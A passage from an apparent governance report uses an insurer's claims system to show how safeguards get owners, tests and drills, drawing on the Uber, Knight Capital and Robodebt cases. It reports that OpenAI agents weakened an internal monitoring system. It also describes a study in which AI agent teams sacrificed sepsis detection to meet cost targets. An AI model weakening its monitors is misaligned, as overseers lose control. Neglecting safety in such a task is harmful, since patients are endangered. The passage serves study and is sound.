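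An organisation can satisfy most of this guidance with a register that lists an owner, a contingency plan and an alert, yet never find out whether any of them works. The insurer should therefore borrow the two proofs from ISO 14971, although that standard is written for medical devices.

### Vendor, deployer and operator

Many decision systems involve a vendor that supplies the software, a deployer that uses it to make decisions, and operators who run it each day. The vendor is usually the "provider" under the AI Act. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

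Suppose the insurer buys its invoice reader from a vendor, and an overnight update makes the reader add a zero to some amounts. If a policyholder types $24,000 instead of $2,400, the claim now matches the misread invoice, and the check lets it through. The vendor's tests may show that the new version is more accurate on average, and the insurer's software reports no error. The only sign is that the check is holding fewer claims than usual, and somebody at the insurer has to watch for that.

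The contract should require the vendor to announce each update in advance, so that Keller's team can first test it on the 300 altered claims. Reviewers, as operators, need to know whom to call when an invoice on the screen doesn't match the amount beside it. The vendor can't take over the second proof, because it doesn't know what mistakes the insurer's customers make. Hospitals have the same problem with Epic's sepsis model, which needs a different threshold at each site.

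At Kenwood High School, the district's safety officials cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway. Nobody at the vendor, the school district or the police seems to have been responsible for making sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert. A register entry covering the whole path of an alert would have had to name an owner for that step.

Organisations can also divide roles in a way that passes a risk to someone less able to deal with it. Under "transference", the UK Government's toolkit includes the option of telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must verify them. This may change who gets the blame, but it reduces harm only if users have the time and information to check. American regulators, by contrast, require brokers themselves to control the financial checks on orders.

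### Whether organisations follow up

BSI, the British standards body, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets for *The cost of AI failure*, a study published in October 2026. The study found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% have an AI governance programme, results repeated in BSI's later report, *Human by Design* (2026). Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47% in the same study had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

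If these figures describe the same respondents, at least 28% of organisations had a failure and didn't report having a formal process for dealing with one (75% + 53% − 100%).

The figures were lower in 2025. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) gives 24% for governance programmes that year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis* reports that 29% had processes for managing AI incidents promptly. The earlier research used two polls of over 850 leaders, according to BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). The figures probably did rise, but the samples and perhaps the questions changed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. BSI also sells AI governance training and assessments, which gives it a reason to publicise a gap.

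In an IBM survey from the same month, 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year (*Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, 2026). Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in eight countries in Europe and the Gulf.

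Some of the other 60% may also have acted. The insurer could repair its web form and add an invoice check without changing its governance policy, or it could rewrite the policy and leave the form broken. A better measure of follow-up would be whether the particular fault was fixed and whether anyone proved it.

ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and risk, asked European professionals in these fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-nine percent didn't know, and 21% said it would take half an hour or less. According to TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea*, 20% were unsure who was responsible for AI failures. These answers are more worrying than the executives' because an organisation would call people like these respondents in an emergency, and a stop procedure they don't know about is unlikely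 to work quickly.

Older organisations are also more likely to have an owner for AI compliance. In BSI's 2025 data, 63% of those more than ten years old had a dedicated person or team, compared with 41% of those less than five years old. BSI argues that a named person brings clarity and direction, but found little evidence that any one way of organising AI governance prevents failures better than the others.

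These surveys all rely on what people say about their own organisations. None compares a register with the software it describes, so they can't show how many safeguards marked as complete exist and work. The insurer can check its own register by picking 20 completed entries at random and asking each owner for both proofs. Even if all 20 pass, up to about 14% of the full register could still be faulty, so one clean audit isn't enough reason to stop checking.

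### One owner or shared responsibility

People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before the recording of the victim ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

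Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in AI agents and tested ways to prevent it. They had either one agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders) build software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They told the agents that the software should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

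The agents could not meet both targets. The test set had 28 sepsis patients out of 100, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which target to miss, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

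More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues then checked whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Each coder had a module to write, and the safety of the whole system was in nobody's module. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours:

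| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both the lead and the specification | 32 | 12 |

The project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other coders' work. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models, and combining it with the specification was the most reliable arrangement. The specification seems to work differently, by making each coder more cautious, since it barely changed how often anyone tested the result. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

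Several common management arrangements did not close the gap. The coders reviewed one another's work, in some runs with instructions to look for safety problems. In other runs, they had to report concerns to the project manager. Srinivasan and colleagues also told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. That didn't reliably help either, which is a concern for organisations that make everyone responsible for safety.

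The explanation is less certain than the results. The researchers didn't assign testing, noticing and fixing at random, so something else may have caused both these behaviours and the better scores. A Claude model labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

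The result applies even less to human teams. An AI agent serving as safety lead never goes on leave and doesn't risk angering a colleague by rewriting their code. People may also become less careful once someone else is the safety lead. The seizure experiment supports the idea that people in groups leave problems to one another, but it didn't test whether appointing a lead helps. The size of the improvement in the AI teams therefore can't be used to estimate how much the insurer would gain.

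The design of the role is still worth copying, because the same gap between modules exists in companies. Keller owns the invoice check, and other people own the model, the web form and the letters. Even if they all do their jobs well, a valid claim can still be wrongly refused. The insurer should make one person responsible for all wrongful refusals, give that person time to follow real claims from form to letter, and let them change or stop any part of the system.

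## How safeguards are switched off, ignored or left untested

A safeguard can stop working even when it has a named owner. Maria Keller could prove in September that the invoice check worked, but by December someone might have loosened its limit, or the program might have crashed unnoticed. Investigators have documented similar failures at Uber, the trading firm Knight Capital and an Australian welfare scheme.

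### Uber's test car, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, both companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

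Uber had also restricted its own software's emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only when this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

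Uber had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car swerve or brake violently. That worry had some basis, since another vehicle had rear-ended a test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB doesn't link those crashes to sudden braking.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
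| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins the one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and the car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph if the brakes had reached the software's maximum force the instant it predicted the collision. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the estimate is still above 30 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

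Volvo's own system would probably have made a much larger difference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. With no action from the operator, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and it had designed the pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time.

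That left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

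Uber had made that problem worse by removing the second operator from its cars. It filmed the remaining operator but rarely checked the recordings.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own software was driving. The second change showed that engineers could solve the incompatibility. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

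### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software sent millions of unwanted orders to American stock exchanges in 45 minutes. The fault lay in its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them out. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the settlement order from the American markets regulator, it developed over nine years:

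1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting which had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg at the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.
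5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight had received 212 small customer orders, but it traded 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million per minute of the fault.

The first signs were emails that Knight's system began sending to a group of staff at about 8:01 a.m., before trading opened. There were 97, each mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. But somebody would still have had to understand them, and an employee who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier might have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring.

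Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

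When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A review that only tests existing safeguards can miss places where one is needed but missing.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

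### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits since 2010. The software compared the income they had declared each fortnight with the annual income in their tax office records. To do so, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly declares no income while on benefits, but the calculation attributes $1,000 of income to each of those 13 fortnights, so she appears to have been overpaid.

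Such cases were common. An analysis in The Conversation, based on data supplied to the later inquiry, covered two benefits whose recipients made up 75% of the people affected. Only 20% to 40% of people on those benefits had earnings while receiving them. For most of the others, any wages in the tax record must have come from other parts of the year.

An official with the payslips would have seen the mistake. But Robodebt began with a manual process in 2015, moved online in 2016 and brought staff back in only later, according to BTW Media. The online version sent people a letter asking them to disprove the discrepancy or pay, according to the Law Society Journal. They often needed bank statements and payslips from years earlier. The department could have demanded these documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,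 requiring urgent reform*.

The change made recipients the main check on the software, even though they had fewer records than the department and less power to obtain them. A person who had lost their payslips, moved house or fallen ill could end up with a debt simply because nobody had corrected the calculation.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts from income averaging alone. BTW Media lists recipients, community lawyers, frontline staff and journalists among those who noticed the problem, and concludes that detecting it was not enough to control it.

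The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called the method a "patently unreliable methodology" and wrote that there seemed to have been little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, but this figure comes from a government whose political opponents had run the scheme.

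The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends several ways to get warnings to someone who can act on them. It recommends that the welfare agency have a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior officers, and that managers have a process for responding to frontline staff. It also recommends that the agency stop collecting a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection to continue.

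### Six routes to neglect

These cases, together with Citigroup's, cover six ways for an organisation to lose a safeguard:

| Route | Documented case | How it could happen at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled for convenience | Uber's software switches off Volvo's braking | An engineer turns off the invoice check during an update and forgets it |
| Threshold loosened | Citigroup raises a price limit from 5% to 15% | A manager raises the invoice limit to reduce delays |
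| Exception made permanent | Citigroup leaves the higher limit in place for 26 months | An exemption for storm claims still applies in spring |
| Message without a recipient | Knight's staff leave 97 emails unread | Alerts go to a shared inbox |
| Removed during a migration | Robodebt moves from manual checks to an online system | A new web form sends claims past the invoice check |
| Repair deferred | Knight leaves unused code on its servers for nine years | A request to cover broker claims stays open |

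Uber had a real technical conflict to solve, but the NTSB criticised it for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it. AI agents can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026).

Most of these decisions look reasonable to the person making them, because the trouble a safeguard causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. The insurer's invoice check holds about 1,000 claims a day, and some of those policyholders phone to complain. The check also saves about 30 people a day from a wrongful refusal, but they never find out.

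Suppose the manager responds to the complaints by raising the limit from double the invoice to ten times it. Complaints fall and nothing seems to go wrong. But the check only holds amounts above the limit, and an extra zero makes the typed amount exactly ten times the invoice, so the check now misses the error it was meant to catch.

Migrations can also remove safeguards, because engineers usually copy the functions people ask for, and nobody asks for a check they didn't know existed. The Robodebt commission recommended that when the agency means to exclude a group of people from a compliance process, it should document the criteria and normally write the mechanism into the technical specification. An engineer building the next version might then find it.

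### Hidden failures and the time between tests

A crash in the insurer's claims model stops decisions, so everyone notices, but if the invoice check crashes and fails open, decisions continue as usual. Engineers call this a hidden failure. It stays hidden until somebody tests the safeguard or it is needed. Knight's missing counter was a hidden failure for seven years, until the first time it was needed.

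Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults occur, and T the time between tests. The chance of a fault during one interval is about λ × T. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next test finds it. That gives

average chance of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2.

With one fault every two years, λ is 0.5 a year. The invoice check prevents about 30 serious mistakes a day, so the insurer can estimate how many would get through:

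| Time between tests | Chance that the check is broken | Days broken per year | Serious mistakes let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 91 | 2,700 |
| Three months | 6% | 23 | 680 |
| One month | 2% | 8 | 230 |
| One week | 0.5% | 2 | 50 |

The formula is an approximation that is most accurate when faults are rare compared with tests. For yearly tests, the exact figure is about 21%, because a check that has already broken can't break again before the next test.

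It also assumes that each test finds every fault and that engineers repair the check immediately. Suppose the monthly test sends a claim through the web form but never through the brokers' system, where a fifth of the faults occur. If only a full inspection every two years finds those faults, the average chance of failure is

0.4 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 2 / 2 ≈ 12%.

The insurer would believe the figure was 2%. Running the same test every week would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the test can't find.

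Tests cost money, so more frequent ones aren't always better. If each test costs k and a broken check would cost D over a year, the total yearly cost is k/T + D × λ × T/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2k / (λ × D)).

If each serious mistake costs $5,000, a broken invoice check would cost the insurer about $55 million a year. If a test costs $2,500, the best interval between tests is about five days. For a check whose failure would cost a thousandth as much, it is about five months. Few organisations know λ well enough to calculate the interval exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to tell whether a check needs testing every few days or every few months.

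### Why layers don't simply multiply

Organisations often accept an imperfect safeguard because they have another one behind it. If two layers each miss 10% of serious mistakes, and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Of the insurer's 100 seriously wrong decisions a day, one would get through on average.

Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a misread invoice that misleads the check and the reviewer. These shared failures account for 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the mistakes. Each layer also misses 8% for reasons of its own, so

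share missed by both = 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 2.6%.

| Arrangement | Share of serious mistakes missed |
|---|---|
| One layer | 10% |
| Two layers, independent | 1% |
| Two layers, a fifth of failures shared | 2.6% |
| Three layers, a fifth of failures shared | 2.1% |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1.8% |

The third layer barely helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. Halving the share of failures with a common cause helps more. One way to reduce that share is to have reviewers read the original invoice instead of the data the software extracted from it. The share is hard to estimate because an organisation would need records of many failures, and serious ones are usually too rare.

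The layers in Uber's car depended on each other in another way. The software left the worst emergencies to the operator, and the operator had stopped watching because the software usually drove well. Multiplying the software's miss rate by an alert driver's would have given far too low an estimate of the chance that both would miss a hazard.

### Testing safeguards, and what it costs

Accident investigations are the main evidence here for testing. Investigators can point to a test that would have exposed the fault, but they have no record of the accidents that testing prevented. Although the arithmetic supports frequent tests, these cases don't show how much any particular method reduces harm.

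The most direct way to test a safeguard is fault injection, where engineers deliberately break a component and watch what happens. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. The insurer could stop the invoice check for ten minutes and see whether the software does what the register entry says it should.

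About 1,700 claims would arrive in that time, and the missing check would have caught an average of 0.5 serious mistakes, worth $2,500. The insurer could avoid most of this cost by testing on a copy of the system, but the copy might lack the fault the test is meant to find. A test can also be too small to reveal a fault. Amazon's fallback from its cache would have passed a test that broke one cache, because the database failed only when all the caches broke together.

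Testing with synthetic claims is cheaper. Every ten minutes, the software could submit an invented claim with a typed cost of $24,000 and an invoice for $2,400, and alert the engineer if the check doesn't hold it. This would detect both a crash and the manager's new limit of ten times the invoice. The insurer needs separate synthetic claims for brokers and the telephone line, or it will miss failures there, as the monthly test does.

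The danger of testing is that test data can get into real decisions. Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise in October 2011, and one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted that one system, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders, and its router did so ten months later.

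The insurer should therefore mark each synthetic claim in a way that the payment software always rejects, and test that rejection first.

Synthetic cases can test people as well. Airport scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether staff notice them. The insurer could plant 20 claims with known errors in the reviewers' queue each day, at a daily cost of $400.

Drills test whether people know what to do and have permission to do it. The insurer could call the engineer without warning, tell her that refusals have tripled and time how long she takes to stop them on a copy of the system. Knight's technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. A drill might have revealed that nobody knew who could disconnect it, or when they should. Drills take skilled people away from their work, and announcing them in advance makes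 the response look faster than it would be in a real failure.

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs, and an alert goes off when the signal stops. If the invoice check sends one every minute and the alert fires after three are missing, the insurer learns of a crash within minutes instead of at the next monthly test. A heartbeat from the alert software also shows whether a day without alerts means nothing is wrong or the software has stopped.

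A heartbeat signal proves only that a program is running. Knight's eighth server was running throughout, so an ordinary heartbeat would have given no warning. Including the software's version number in the signal would have exposed the problem, because the eighth server would have reported a different version from the other seven. A second technician could also have found the mismatch, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

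Heartbeats can also cause false alarms. If each of the insurer's 50 safeguards misses a heartbeat once a month for a harmless reason, engineers will get one or two false alarms a day. The software that watches for missing heartbeats should run on a separate network, so that a single fault can't disable both the safeguard and the warning.

Tests don't help much with an approved exception, because the software is working as configured, but an expiry date does. The insurer could let a manager exempt storm claims from the invoice check for 30 days, after which the check returns unless somebody renews the exemption and gives a reason. Expiry dates add work and occasionally cause a bad surprise, such as a check returning in the middle of a second storm, so the owner should get a reminder a week or two in advance.

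Automatic expiry can also remove a protection. Australia's welfare agency marks the files of people who may have trouble dealing with it, and the Robodebt commission recommended removing any feature that lets those marks expire automatically. It said staff should remove a mark only after contacting the person and confirming that the difficulty has passed. At the insurer, an exemption that lets a broker's claims skip the invoice check should expire, but a note that a policyholder is too ill to answer letters should stay until somebody has spoken to her.
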